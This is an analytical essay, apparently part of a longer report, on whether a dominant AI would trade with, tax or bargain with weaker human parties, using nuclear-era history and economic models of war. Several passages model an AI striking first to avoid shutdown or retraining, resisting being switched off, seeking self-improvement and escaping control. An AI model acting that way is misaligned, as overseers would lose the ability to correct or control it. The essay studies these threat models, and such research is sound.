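Bostrom writes that the United States "may have had, or been in a position to achieve" a decisive advantage. Its nuclear stockpile was small for most of the period from 1945 to 1949, with 2 warheads in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949 (US Department of Energy, 1993).

Delivering the bombs was harder still, and Battle (2026), in *Atomic Cowboys*, describes the American atomic monopoly before 1950 as largely a paper tiger. In 1947 the new Strategic Air Command had 22 bombers that could carry an atomic bomb. A war plan from that year called for 34 bombs on 24 cities, and its planners assumed that at least 100 would be available. Some crews would have had to fly one-way missions because their aircraft lacked the range to return. Their target folders were often wrong or out of date, and the United States had no agents inside the Soviet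 Union before 1949. In early 1950, evaluators of a later and much larger plan found that the bomber force could support only a third of the required flights. They expected Soviet defences to destroy half the bombers in daylight raids or a third at night.

In *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, a committee of American officers (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) estimated that if every planned bomb reached its target, atomic attacks on 70 cities could kill as many as 2.7 million people and injure another 4 million. They expected Soviet industrial capacity to fall by 30 to 40 percent, though not permanently. The attacks would not by themselves make the Soviet Union surrender, and would leave most of its people more united and more willing to fight. Soviet armies could still advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, although fuel shortages would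 weaken them later. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, accepted the industrial estimate but treated the psychological conclusions as informed opinion.

On this evidence, the United States in 1949 could do terrible damage but could not force a surrender by bombing alone. This weakness was partly its own choice, since it had demobilised after the war and President Truman held down military spending. The stockpile grew from 13 warheads to 299 between 1947 and 1950, so a government determined to exploit its monopoly might have had far more bombs, and more aircraft to carry them, before the Soviet test. In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor thinks the United States could probably have prevented the Soviet bomb. Another replies that the United States did not know how long its lead would last, since some American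 planners expected the Soviet Union to need 10 to 20 years to build a bomb. Because the strength of the American advantage was unproven and its length unknown, this case is a poor test of how a clearly dominant agent would behave.

The reasons for American restraint are also mixed. Gentile's *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (2000) finds that war planners thought mainly about winning a war with an early atomic offensive, and only secondarily about deterring one. In 1947 an official board that had studied the Bikini atomic tests recommended being ready to strike before an enemy could do significant damage, and the Joint Chiefs marked the relevant paragraphs for the president's attention. In 1950, after the American atomic monopoly had ended, the secretary of the navy publicly called for readiness to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". That year the air force removed the head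 of its war college for openly advocating preventive war.

Gentile attributes the failure of these proposals to uncertainty about what would justify an attack and to the American ideal of never striking first. Truman later wrote that war prevents nothing except peace. Several people close to power wanted a different policy, but the president disagreed and they lost the argument. Their defeat supports Bostrom's view that human restraint depends on norms and institutions as well as on the balance of forces. An AI might have neither such norms nor anyone who could overrule it.

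### What a decisive advantage would require now

A dominant power today would face rivals with nuclear weapons that could survive an attack, which the Soviet Union did not have in 1947. Pimpale argues that an advantage counts as decisive only if it defeats retaliation. Nuclear deterrence works when the victim's leaders are able and willing to strike back, enough of their weapons survive to do so, and the attacker would suffer from the result. An attacker has to break at least one of these conditions, whether by killing the leaders or cutting their communications, destroying every missile and submarine, shooting down any missiles that survive, or sheltering its own population.

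Destroying every weapon a coalition has is much harder than defeating it in battle. If the coalition has 100 hidden weapons and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others, the attacker has only a 37 percent chance of destroying them all. Raising that to 99 percent would require a 99.99 percent success rate on each weapon. A coalition with no chance of winning can therefore remain dangerous if a small part of its force survives.

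*An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, published by the Modern War Institute at the US military academy at West Point, describes sensors that could reveal submarines by their wakes or by tiny disturbances in water temperature, and automated surveillance that could track mobile missiles. The same advances in AI would help the side that is hiding, which could insert false images into satellite feeds or send out underwater drones that mimic a submarine's movements and signature. According to the article, any lead in this contest is likely to be short-lived and hard to measure while it lasts.

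An agent might also gain a decisive advantage without nuclear weapons. Pimpale plans to assess eight routes, including drone swarms, biological weapons, cyberweapons, the capture of industry and the manipulation of people, along with a category for unknown technologies. He sorts them by whether they can be revealed without becoming useless. If a weapon still works after rivals learn of it, threatening to use it may be enough to make them give in without a fight. If it works only while it is secret, as a hidden drone swarm might, the agent has to use it to gain anything from it, and so can't offer terms first even if it would prefer to. Pimpale adds that an agent nearly certain of success has a strong incentive to use the first workable route, because competitors may catch up if it waits.

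Critics whom Pimpale cites doubt that greater intelligence would turn into military power so quickly. They argue that new weapons need energy, materials and physical experiments, that these weapons may fail in their first real use, and that secrets leak. These doubts are about how an agent might get so far ahead, so they don't count against the claim that coalitions would stop mattering if it did.

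An AI that placed no value on cities might be harder to deter than a state. Pimpale notes that threatening to destroy cities does not work on terrorists or dictators who don't care about the people in them, and it would not work on such an AI either. But the AI would still need computers and electricity, and Pimpale points out that current AI development is quite vulnerable to physical attack and hacking. As long as a dominant AI runs on machines that a surviving submarine could hit, a coalition that cannot defeat it can still threaten something it needs.

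## The case that a dominant AI would still trade with weaker parties or tax them

Weaker parties may protect themselves from a dominant AI by being useful to it. The AI may get more of what it wants by letting people keep working than by taking what they have today. It could trade with them for what they make, or tax them by taking part of it without payment. Neither arrangement requires the weaker side to have any chance of winning a fight, so either could in principle continue after the AI holds more than half of all power.

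### Trading with someone who is better at everything

Economists explain trade between unequal parties by comparative advantage. Even if one party makes everything more efficiently, both can gain from trade when they differ in how much of one good they must give up to make another. The forum post *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example in which a person spends 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI spends 5 joules on a hamburger and 20 on a video. The AI uses less energy for both, but it gives up four hamburgers to make a video, while the person gives up only one. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two of the AI's hamburgers, the person gets two hamburgers for the energy of one, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20. Both are better off at any exchange rate between one and four hamburgers per video.

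A bigger gap in ability need not end such trade. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes a lawyer, Alice, who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant, Betty, takes an hour and charges $300. Alice saves $200 by hiring Betty, because half an hour of Alice's time is worth $500. If Alice could bill $2,000 an hour, she would save $700. A more capable AI would likewise lose more by spending its time on low-value work, so it might gain more from hiring people.

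Both examples compare trading only with not trading, but a dominant AI could also take what the weaker party owns. Trading for the cat video saves the AI 10 joules, while seizing the 10,000 joules the person would have used to make it would let the AI make 500 videos. Trade beats seizure only if, over time, people are worth more to the AI as producers than their property would be without them.

### Olson's stationary bandit

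The economist Mancur Olson made this argument about human rulers in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), which starts from a puzzle about China in the 1920s. The warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed his subjects heavily, but he also suppressed bandits and defeated the army of a bandit leader called White Wolf. Most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the bandits, even though he never stopped taking from them.

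Olson argues that a roving bandit has no reason to leave his victims anything, since he will soon be gone. People learn that producing is pointless, and soon there is little to steal. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can take part of everyone's income each year. His subjects keep the rest, so they have a reason to work and save, and he collects more than he could by looting. He also gains from protecting them, because he has what Olson calls an "encompassing interest" in his territory. If he collects a third of any increase in national income, he will keep paying for public works as long as each extra dollar he spends raises that income by at least three dollars.

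The same self-interest leads the ruler to collect as much tax revenue as he can. Suppose output would be 100 without taxes and falls by 1 for every percentage point of tax. A tax of 20 percent brings in 16, a tax of 50 percent brings in 25, and a tax of 80 percent brings in 16. The ruler chooses 50 percent, which leaves his subjects with 25 of the 100 they could have produced. Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle.

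A ruler who expects to lose power soon behaves more like a roving bandit. According to Olson, he gains by confiscating any asset that would yield less tax during his remaining time than it is worth today. If a farm is worth 100 and yields 8 a year in tax, a ruler will seize it if he expects to last ten years but not if he expects to last twenty.

The ruler must also control everyone who takes things in his territory. Salib and Goldstein quote a historian's account of early modern Portugal, where the Inquisition seized all its victims' assets and used the money to find more victims. Many merchants lost everything, foreigners became reluctant to do business with the Portuguese, and the king could do little to stop the Inquisition. A dominant AI made up of many loosely coordinated copies might have the same trouble restraining them.

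### Thompson's four situations

Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, applies this reasoning to AI in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026, first posted in November 2025). He imagines a superintelligent AI that cares nothing for people and wants zinc, perhaps to make paperclips. People own the zinc, and the AI can buy it or take it. Thompson works through four situations, weakening people's position each time.

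Thompson first considers people who can punish theft, for example by fining the AI or limiting its electricity and computing power. The AI gains most from unpunished theft, less from trade, and least from punished theft. People will punish a theft only if doing so harms them less than letting it pass. If a theft would harm them by 10 and punishing it would harm them by 6, they would punish it, so the AI trades instead. If punishing it would harm them by 12, they would do nothing, so the AI steals. Thompson notes that people may have to tolerate some theft, as societies tolerate some crime. An AI might exploit this by stealing amounts too small to be worth punishing. A dominant AI would not need to keep its thefts small, since it could evade or undo any punishment.

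In the second situation, the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong AIs control the neighbouring territories. People can move part of their zinc production to a rival that takes less. They will leave for good if the local AI takes everything, so an AI that is patient enough takes only as much as they will tolerate without leaving. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". Each AI overpowers the people in its territory, but none is dominant, because its rivals are equally strong. People benefit from this balance of power without having to fight in a coalition, as long as some rival would treat them better and the AIs do not collude.

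The third situation is that of a dominant AI with no rivals, and people have no way to resist or escape. The AI can take everything at once, for a gain of S. People then have little reason to produce, so it gains only a small amount s in each later year. Alternatively, it can collect a tax T every year, low enough that people keep working. Let δ be its discount factor, the present worth of a unit of gain one year later. Taxing forever is worth T/(1 − δ), and taking everything is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good when

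δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s)

For example, if S is 100, T is 20 and s is 5, the threshold is 80/95, or about 0.84. An AI with a discount factor of 0.9 values the taxes at 200 and looting at 145, so it taxes. With a discount factor of 0.8, it values the taxes at 100 and looting at 120, so it loots.

Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient, because it has no natural lifespan and can be restored from backups. He also warns against trying to make AIs safer by giving them short-sighted goals, since an impatient AI that became powerful would have more reason to loot.

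But a long-lived AI could still have a low discount factor. In this example, looting brings in an extra 80 in the first year and loses 15 in every later year. An AI that could invest the 80 at a return of 19 percent a year would gain more by looting, however long it expected to live, unless its tax revenue also grew. The risk of losing power also favors looting, as it does for Olson's rulers. Even an AI that valued next year's gains as much as this year's would loot if it faced more than about a 16 percent chance each year of losing control. So a dominant AI that still feared a coalition might treat people worse than one that felt secure.

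In Thompson's fourth situation, the AI can deal with people only once, so it cannot come back to tax them. He adapts economist Peter Leeson's model of trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. The AI would take any zinc people stockpiled, so they produce only enough for their own use and offer to make more if the AI pays in advance. Let E be the AI's gain from buying zinc, I its gain from ignoring people and doing something else, and β the factor by which it discounts E because it must wait for delivery. The AI pays if β is at least I/E. If E is 30 and I is 24, β must be at least 0.8. People then deliver, because the AI could otherwise seize what little they have.

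In Thompson's own ranking of outcomes, people do best when the AI pays for their zinc and worse when it taxes them, although he presents this situation as the bleakest. They get paid here because the AI cannot stay to collect a tax. The result also assumes that people's future work is the only thing worth taking. If the AI could seize the mine and dig the zinc itself, or force people to dig, it would have no reason to pay them.

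### When machines can replace people

In Thompson's model, an AI that loots people gains little each year afterward, because people who have lost everything produce little. He argues from comparative advantage that even an AI better than people at making zinc would want them to do it, because its computing power would be worth more elsewhere, perhaps in designing spacecraft or nanomachines.

Suppose instead that the AI could earn 25 a year by working the seized resources with its own machines. Thompson does not calculate this case, but raising s from 5 to 25 in his formula gives a threshold of 80/75, or about 1.07. A discount factor is always below 1, so the AI would not choose taxation however patient it was.

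| Yearly gain from the seized resources | Lowest discount factor at which the AI taxes |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.89 |
| 15 | 0.94 |
| 19 | 0.99 |
| 20 or more | none |

The threshold reaches 1 when the AI could earn as much from the seized resources as it collects in tax. A patient AI would therefore tax people only while they paid it more than it could earn by replacing them. After that, only what it would lose by fighting could keep it from seizing everything.

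A strong state usually does better by trading with a weak neighbour than by conquering it. Most income in a modern economy comes from people's work, conquest would destroy much of what makes a country worth having, and people are hard to force into skilled work. Advanced AI could change this. If AI can do the same work, no one will pay a person much more than it costs to run the AI. People would then live mainly on income from land, minerals and other property, which is much easier to seize than skill. Peaceful trade between strong and weak countries today would then be little evidence of how a dominant AI would behave.

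Salib and Goldstein reply that people may stay useful longer than many expect. Training data for some tasks may be scarce, and robots may remain worse than human hands at delicate work. AIs trained on human writing might prefer that people do certain things. Salib and Goldstein doubt that these advantages would last forever, so their longer-term case rests on comparative advantage, which depends on what the AI is short of.

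If the AI is short of energy, employing people wastes it, because people need energy too. In the cat video example, the AI would have to give up 10,000 joules to support work it could do itself with 20. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. But if the AI is short of advanced computer chips, which people don't need to live, it could pay people in energy or medicines to maintain its servers and save its chips for more valuable work.

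Salib and Goldstein suggest that a powerful AI might end its energy shortage by building fusion reactors. But such an AI might also make more chips, or build simple maintenance robots that needed almost none. People would remain worth hiring only if the AI stayed short of something human workers don't need and couldn't build machines that did their work for less than it takes to support them.

*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) also casts doubt on the idea that a larger gap in ability makes trade more valuable. In its model of an economy of people and AI agents, once some agents are much more powerful than the rest, the less capable ones stop using the powerful agents' products and services and therefore get no economic benefit from them. So whether trade grows or stops as the gap widens depends on how the economy is modeled.

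Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people. He thinks it would have little reason to steal, and that people might pay it to limit harm such as pollution. But an AI that didn't need human labour could still want the land, metals and sunlight that people use. It could also seize the property people would use to pay it.

### Whether a tax counts as cooperation

In Thompson's third situation, the AI never trades, because it can get zinc through a tax without paying for it. Thompson calls taxation "a kind of theft". In this part of the model, nothing people could do would change what the AI does.

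Thompson accepts that the arrangement could amount to slavery, which he describes as owning a right to someone's output without paying the market price for it. A patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education as far as they increased what it could extract, and would avoid torture if torture reduced output. He takes some comfort from this, because it protects people from pointless cruelty. But the owner's self-interest gives it no reason to look after people whose work doesn't cover the cost of their keep, such as those too old or ill to work.

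A dominant AI that taxes people cooperates with them only by holding back, as a beekeeper does by leaving the hive enough honey for the winter. It would let people keep whatever share brings it the most. This incentive may stop the AI from destroying them, which matters a great deal, but it does not entitle them to a fair share.

Thompson describes one way the arrangement could become more generous. Rulers have sometimes limited their own powers so that their subjects would invest more, and an AI might likewise commit itself to a fixed tax schedule, a cap on its share or a fair procedure before it took anything. If people produced enough extra as a result, the AI would gain too. But no one could hold a dominant AI to these limits, so they would last only while the AI would lose more output by breaking them than it would gain. This means they too depend on human work being hard to replace.

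### Legal rights for AIs

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as corporations can, so that people and AIs can trade as legal parties. They propose this for people's safety, not for the welfare of AIs.

Under current law an AI is its owner's property, and the owner has strong reason to shut down or retrain one with the wrong goals. An AI that expects this has a reason to strike first, and people who expect that have a reason to strike before it does. Salib and Goldstein give illustrative payoffs. If both sides leave each other alone, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Whatever the other side does, each does better by attacking, so they fight, although both would prefer peace. A contract not to attack wouldn't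 help, because an attack could leave no court to enforce it.

Courts can enforce small contracts, though, such as computing time in exchange for a new vaccine. If each deal gives both sides a gain of 3, then after 1,667 deals each side has gained 5,001, more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and write that including it would generally just mean more rounds. That holds only if the agent is patient enough. With a discount factor of 0.99 per deal, an endless series of deals is worth only 300. For the series to be worth more than 5,000, the discount factor must be above 0.9994 per deal. With a deal every day, that comes to about 0.80 per year, which a fairly patient AI could meet. With one deal a year, almost no agent would be patient enough.

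Even when there is enough trade to make peace stable, mutual attack is stable too, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by staying peaceful. Salib and Goldstein therefore favour granting the rights early, while people could still simply control AIs. Giving up that control would be a sacrifice, so it would be a credible sign that people meant to cooperate.

There is also evidence that trade reduces violence. Hindus and Muslims have less conflict today in Indian cities where they have long traded with each other. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But in these cases neither side could replace the other with machines.

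Salib and Goldstein limit their proposal to AIs of "moderate power", which people cannot reliably control but which cannot reliably overpower people. They concede that no cooperation is possible at the limit of AI power. They think this limit is far off, because to reach it an AI would have to be able to defeat people with almost no losses or risk, or have no shortage that human work could relieve.

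Contracts would probably stop working well before that limit. A court can make an AI pay only if someone can seize its assets or restrict what it does. A dominant AI could take delivery, refuse to pay and ignore the judgment. It would still want the next delivery, but as Thompson's third situation shows, it could secure that more cheaply by taxing people than by paying them. Legal rights therefore depend on rough parity of power more than comparative advantage does.

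The rights might also help an AI outgrow that parity, since it could spend its earnings on weapons, influence or better versions of itself. Salib and Goldstein would forbid such spending and deny AIs any right to improve or copy themselves freely or to keep their activities private. They would base penalties on how much a violation helped the AI escape control, not on the harm it had done so far. They argue that a moderately powerful AI without rights would attack anyway, so granting rights would at worst delay the conflict. They acknowledge that the delay could turn a fight people had some chance of winning into one they were sure to lose.

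Fair trade alone could make an AI dominant. Suppose an AI of power 10 faces rivals with a combined power of 12. If trade adds 3 to the AI's power and 0.5 to theirs, it ends up ahead, 13 to 12.5, even though every deal made both sides better off.

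## The case that settlement is cheaper than conquest

Trade and taxation protect weaker parties only while their work is worth more to the stronger side than their property. Even if they produce nothing, the stronger side might still prefer to let them keep a little, because conquest involves some damage, delay or risk.

The argument comes from the political scientist Fearon (1995), who asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* why states fight when fighting is costly. Even the winner would have done better to get the same result without a war. Explaining a war therefore requires showing why the two sides could not find a deal that both preferred to fighting, not just that the war was worth its costs.

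### The bargaining range

In Fearon's example, two people can share $100 if they agree on a split. Either can go to war instead, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the full $100. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each. Neither should accept less than that, but any split that gives each of them between $31 and $69 is better for both than war.

More generally, let the prize be worth 1, and let A win a war with probability p. War costs A an amount a and costs B an amount b, so it is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. If A gets a share x in peace, A prefers peace when x is more than p − a, and B prefers it when 1 − x is more than 1 − p − b. Both therefore prefer peace for any x between

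p − a and p + b

This is the bargaining range. Its width is a + b, which does not depend on p. If A becomes more likely to win, the range moves in A's favour, but it closes only if the costs disappear.

Fearon measures the costs of war, a and b, relative to the value of winning. If two sides have little to gain from defeating each other, a and b are large even when a war would do little damage. The same war would therefore have a higher relative cost for an AI with hardly any use for what people own than for one that wanted Earth's industry as a base for expanding into space.

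B can get at most 1 − p + a, because A would rather fight than accept less than p − a. Suppose A is the agent of power 120 from the earlier example and B is a coalition of power 12. Under the contest formula with m = 2, A wins 99 percent of the time. If A would lose the equivalent of 2 percent of the prize by fighting, B can get at most 1 − 0.99 + 0.02 = 3 percent.

An agent's losses from conquest probably shrink as its lead in power widens. Under Lanchester's square law, an agent of power 13 loses 8 units in beating a coalition of power 12, while an agent of power 120 loses only about 0.6. With a 99.99 percent chance of winning and losses of 0.1 percent, the most the coalition can get from a settlement drops to 0.11 percent, so the agent still gains by settling but gives up almost nothing.

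The weaker side may get even less. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) describes a negotiation in which one side makes a final offer, giving the other exactly what it could expect from fighting, after subtracting its war costs, and keeping everything saved by avoiding war. If the dominant agent makes the offer, a coalition with a 1 percent chance of winning gets less than 1 percent. If war would cost the coalition more than its small chance of victory is worth, it would rather surrender for nothing than fight.

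Peace can use up resources too. Powell notes that a state may prefer war if deterring an enemy forever would take more resources than trying to eliminate it. Suppose the agent of power 120 would have to spend 3 percent of the prize on guarding against its neighbours, and conquest would end that need. The most it would leave them then falls from 3 percent to zero. A dominant agent has a reason to settle only while it would lose more through conquest, counting the risk, than through living beside the people it spared.

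### Barnett's case for compromise

Matthew Barnett, of the AI startup Mechanize, has used Fearon's reasoning to argue that misaligned AIs would probably compromise with people. He did so in April 2024 on the Effective Altruism Forum, in a discussion under Leong (2024), *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, a post that shared a paper by Leonard Dung. Dung argues that AIs with the wrong goals will permanently disempower humanity by 2100.

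Barnett replied that for rational parties who can communicate and have enough information, war is usually costlier, riskier and more wasteful than trade. Economists' models of war usually assume that people, firms and countries care nothing for one another's goals, yet they do not predict that war is the norm. Barnett also pointed out that most people he asks expect genetically engineered humans, or human minds running on computers, to trade with ordinary humans even after becoming far more powerful. He thinks people should expect the same of AIs, because the cost of war restrains the stronger side in each case.

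Barnett does not expect an equal split. People might receive less than 1 percent of the world's income but be well treated and have a high standard of living. He considers this acceptable and more or less the default outcome. In an entry from the same month in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, he writes that probably no single AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He expects misaligned AIs to seek legal rights, take jobs and buy what they want.

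Barnett says that the models remain valid when the parties differ greatly in power. A bargaining range does still exist in that case, but the share the weaker side can get does not stay the same. In his reply under Leong's post, Dung said he thinks the argument fails for a single, well-coordinated agent that is powerful enough and cares nothing for people's freedom or welfare. He thought such an agent would plausibly try to take control, often with terrible results. He found it hard to predict what would happen if the agent were less unified or shared some human values.

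### What a small share would buy

Critics answer Barnett that a peace worth 3 percent could be a disaster. Even if everyone lived as densely as in Bangladesh, by far the most densely populated large country, with about 1,300 people per square kilometre, the world's 8 billion people would fill about 6 million square kilometres, or nearly 5 percent of ice-free land. A 3 percent share would house only about 5 billion of them and leave no room for farms, which now take up about a third of all land. If people's chance of winning stayed at 1 percent, the AI would leave them a third only if it stood to lose about a third of everything at stake through conquest.

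People also use nearly all the raw materials now produced. Better technology could reduce how much each person needs, but it would take time to spread, and people would still need food in the meantime.

A small share could be enough if the total were much larger. The Sun gives off about 2 billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so 3 percent of its output would be more than 60 million times what Earth receives now. If world economic output grew a hundredfold, 1 percent of it would equal everything produced today.

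Settlement would be hardest in the early years, because an AI bent on expansion would value resources most when it could use them to build more mines, power stations and spacecraft. If its economy doubled every year, each unit of resources it left to people today would mean about a thousand fewer units for it in ten years. It might therefore be willing to leave people a planet's worth of resources later, but not to leave them Earth now, when they need it.

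### When the last share is worth little

The calculations so far assume that the AI values every unit of resources equally. Fearon calls a party risk-averse if it values each extra unit less than the one before, as most people do, and shows that risk aversion widens the bargaining range. A range can then exist even if war costs nothing.

Suppose A wins 99 percent of the time and fighting neither uses up nor destroys anything. If both sides value every unit equally, A demands at least 99 percent and B at least 1 percent, so only one split is acceptable to both. If each side instead values a share at its square root, A accepts any share whose square root is at least 0.99, or about 98 percent and up. B accepts any share whose square root is at least 0.01, or 0.01 percent and up. Both would then accept any split that gives B between 0.01 and about 2 percent.

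The table adds the costs of war to A, relative to the value A places on winning everything. The last column describes an AI that is satisfied quickly, getting from the first 1 percent of resources about half of its maximum value (its value for a share x is 1.01x/(x + 0.01)).

| A's chance of winning | Cost of war to A | B's maximum if A values every unit equally | B's maximum if value grows with the square root | B's maximum if A is satisfied quickly |
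|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15% | 35% | 58% | 98% |
| 99% | 2% | 3% | 6% | 76% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 0.11% | 0.22% | 10% |

The weaker side does far better if the value the AI places on additional resources diminishes steeply rather than mildly, because an AI that already has nearly all it wants would be risking most of its satisfaction for a small gain. Even with a 99 percent chance of winning, such an AI would rather give up three quarters of everything than fight.

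These figures are maximums, and an AI that is easily satisfied could still bargain hard and offer people almost nothing. But it would lose very little by being generous, so a slight concern for people, or a small doubt about its own strength, could lead it to leave them a large share. Bostrom warns that an AI might value its last unit of resources as much as its first. Such an AI would need a much stronger reason to be generous, so his warning matters even if the AI prefers bargaining to war.

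### Hidden strength

Fearon gives three reasons why rational parties might fight even when a bargaining range exists. One is that they disagree about who would win. If each person in the $100 example is certain of winning, each expects $80 from fighting, so no split can satisfy both.

Two rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate, so Fearon attributes such disagreements to information that one side has and the other lacks. They could share what they know, but each gains from misleading the other. A weak side bluffs to get a better deal, and a strong side may hide a weapon that works only while it is secret.

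In a comment on Leong's post, Wei Dai described an AI that expects to win a war with 99 percent probability, facing people who think their own chance is 50 percent. If the AI would lose 2 percent of what is at stake by fighting and people would lose 5 percent, the AI demands at least 97 percent and people at least 45 percent, so no division satisfies both. Barnett agreed that this could happen. Dai also pointed out that economists have not settled which model best explains real wars, and that many realistic changes to the simplest model do predict war.

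A large gap in power leaves less room for error. People who would lose the same 5 percent by fighting will refuse the AI's offer of 3 percent if they think they have more than an 8 percent chance of winning. Fearon's model also treats each side as a single rational decision-maker, but humanity has many governments, and one that was too optimistic could start a war for all of them.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein (2025) argues that people and AIs of roughly human-level power are especially likely to disagree about each side's chance of winning a war. Scores on AI tests don't translate into a chance of victory, and neither side would have an earlier war between them to learn from. People understand little of how AIs reach their decisions, and AIs might interpret the same evidence differently than people do. Many people may also assume that AIs will always be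 obedient tools, and so put their own chance of winning at 100 percent.

Outsiders can see some of an AI's strength but not all of it. Delaney, writing about rival states in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, notes that satellite images reveal the size of data centres but not the algorithms running in them. Strength will be harder to judge if developers keep their best models to themselves for longer. A dominant AI might solve this problem by demonstrating its strength, but that could do serious harm or show people how to defend themselves.

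Better information does not always lead to peace. During the 1930s, Britain and France made growing concessions to Germany while they were unsure what would satisfy Hitler. Powell finds that Britain became more willing to fight as its doubts faded. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way to accommodate Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east.

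### Promises a growing AI cannot make

Fearon's second reason for war is a commitment problem, in which both sides now prefer a deal to fighting, but one will later be able and tempted to break it. Powell finds that rapid shifts in power cause several such problems.

Suppose an AI has a 30 percent chance of beating humanity today, and war would destroy 20 percent of all resources. By fighting now, people can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 56 percent of all resources, this year and every year after. If the AI's chance rises to 90 percent next year, it can expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 percent by fighting and will accept no less. People can then count on at most 28 percent, whatever the AI promises today.

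People who cared enough about later years, with a discount factor above about 0.61, would do better to fight at once even if the AI offered them everything for the first year. The AI might sincerely want to avoid that war and still be unable to prevent it, because it would later gain by breaking the promise people need.

Powell gives a general condition for two patient sides. If war destroys a share d of all resources and the rising side's chance of winning increases by Δ from one period to the next, they will fight when

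Δ(1 − d) > d

With d = 0.2, a war starts if the AI's chance of winning rises by more than 25 percentage points in one period. A rise from 30 to 90 percent in three yearly steps of 20 points would stay below that threshold at each step. A slow rise thus gives each side time to adjust the terms.

Goldstein expects AI to produce sudden shifts. Developers can make AIs more capable by using more data and computing power, and some abilities appear abruptly along the way. AIs that help build better AIs could speed this up.

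If an already dominant agent has a 99 percent chance of winning a war, further growth can add at most 1 point, which is too little to make people attack when war would destroy 2 percent of everything. The danger to people is that their share could shrink. They might settle for 3 percent of everything today, but once the agent's chance reaches 99.99 percent and war would destroy only 0.1 percent, it will have no reason to leave them more than 0.11 percent, and they would have no better option than to accept.

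### Concessions that add to the other side's power

In the example above, the AI's power grows regardless of what the two sides agree to. A deal can also shift power, since the side that gains land or computers today may use them to make new demands tomorrow. In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996), Fearon models two states that repeatedly divide territory, where each division determines their chances of winning a war over the next one.

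If each state's chance of winning changes smoothly with its territory, the states never fight. One gradually gives up land to the other, and the outcome depends on how much military advantage each piece of land brings. In the contest formula with m = 2, a state that holds 60 percent of the territory has a 69 percent chance of winning, so it can demand more. Once it holds 69 percent, its chance rises to 83 percent and it can demand more again, until the smaller state has little or nothing left. With m = 0.5, a state that holds 60 percent has only a 55 percent chance of winning, so it has to give up some land, and the two settle near an even split.

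Fearon finds that a smaller state may eventually accept elimination rather than fight a destructive war it would almost surely lose. People could likewise lose everything to a stronger AI through a series of peaceful agreements, each better for them at the time than war. Abrupt changes in military power can lead to war, for example if a state would suddenly gain a large advantage by taking the far bank of a river.

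Goldstein identifies two likely disputes of this kind between people and AIs. An AI would want to improve itself, and even limited permission would make it stronger in the next negotiation. People would want to be able to switch the AI off, and an AI that agreed to this would become weaker.

### Goods that cannot be divided

Fearon's third reason is that some goods may be impossible to divide. Before the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, the two sides disagreed about which prince should become king of Spain, and the throne could have only one occupant. Fearon thinks this explains few wars, because one side can usually compensate the other with money or a concession on another issue. The parties can also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have done to share out construction contracts.

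Powell argues that even an indivisible prize leaves room for a deal. If A would win a war over it with probability p, the two sides could instead hold a lottery that A wins with probability p, which gives each side the same chance of winning without the damage of war. But the loser might refuse to hand over the prize, so indivisibility is really a commitment problem.

An AI whose goal required control of everything could also gain from a settlement, even though 99 percent of the world would be nearly worthless to it. It could avoid the losses of conquest by offering a lottery that gave people a 1 percent chance of keeping everything. But if people won, a dominant AI could take everything anyway.

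### Limits on a war, and ways to prevent one

Even if bargaining fails, two sides may be able to limit their war. Goldstein gives an example in which each side gets 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one shows restraint, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side does best by matching the other, so each will show restraint if it expects the other to. Human enemies have limited their wars by relying on conspicuous lines such as rivers, national borders and the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. They have also spared enemy civilians, partly to protect their own. AIs may have no civilians or cities, and their data centres may be inside human cities, which would make it harder to find a line that both sides could respect.

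To reduce disagreements about strength, Goldstein recommends war games, better tests of AIs' military abilities and research into how AIs make decisions. To prevent sudden shifts in power, he would limit how fast AIs improve and stop them from improving other AIs. He also suggests giving AIs a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica, so that both sides have a border to respect, and letting them take part in democratic politics. Limiting how fast AIs improve addresses the commitment problem most directly, but only if people can still enforce the limit.

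AIs that could read one another's code, or build successors designed to keep a deal, might be able to make promises that people cannot. Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* warns that early AIs may be able to start destructive conflicts before they can do either. They would then be little better than people at reaching deals that each side can trust. People would also need some way to check the code an AI showed them or the successor it built.

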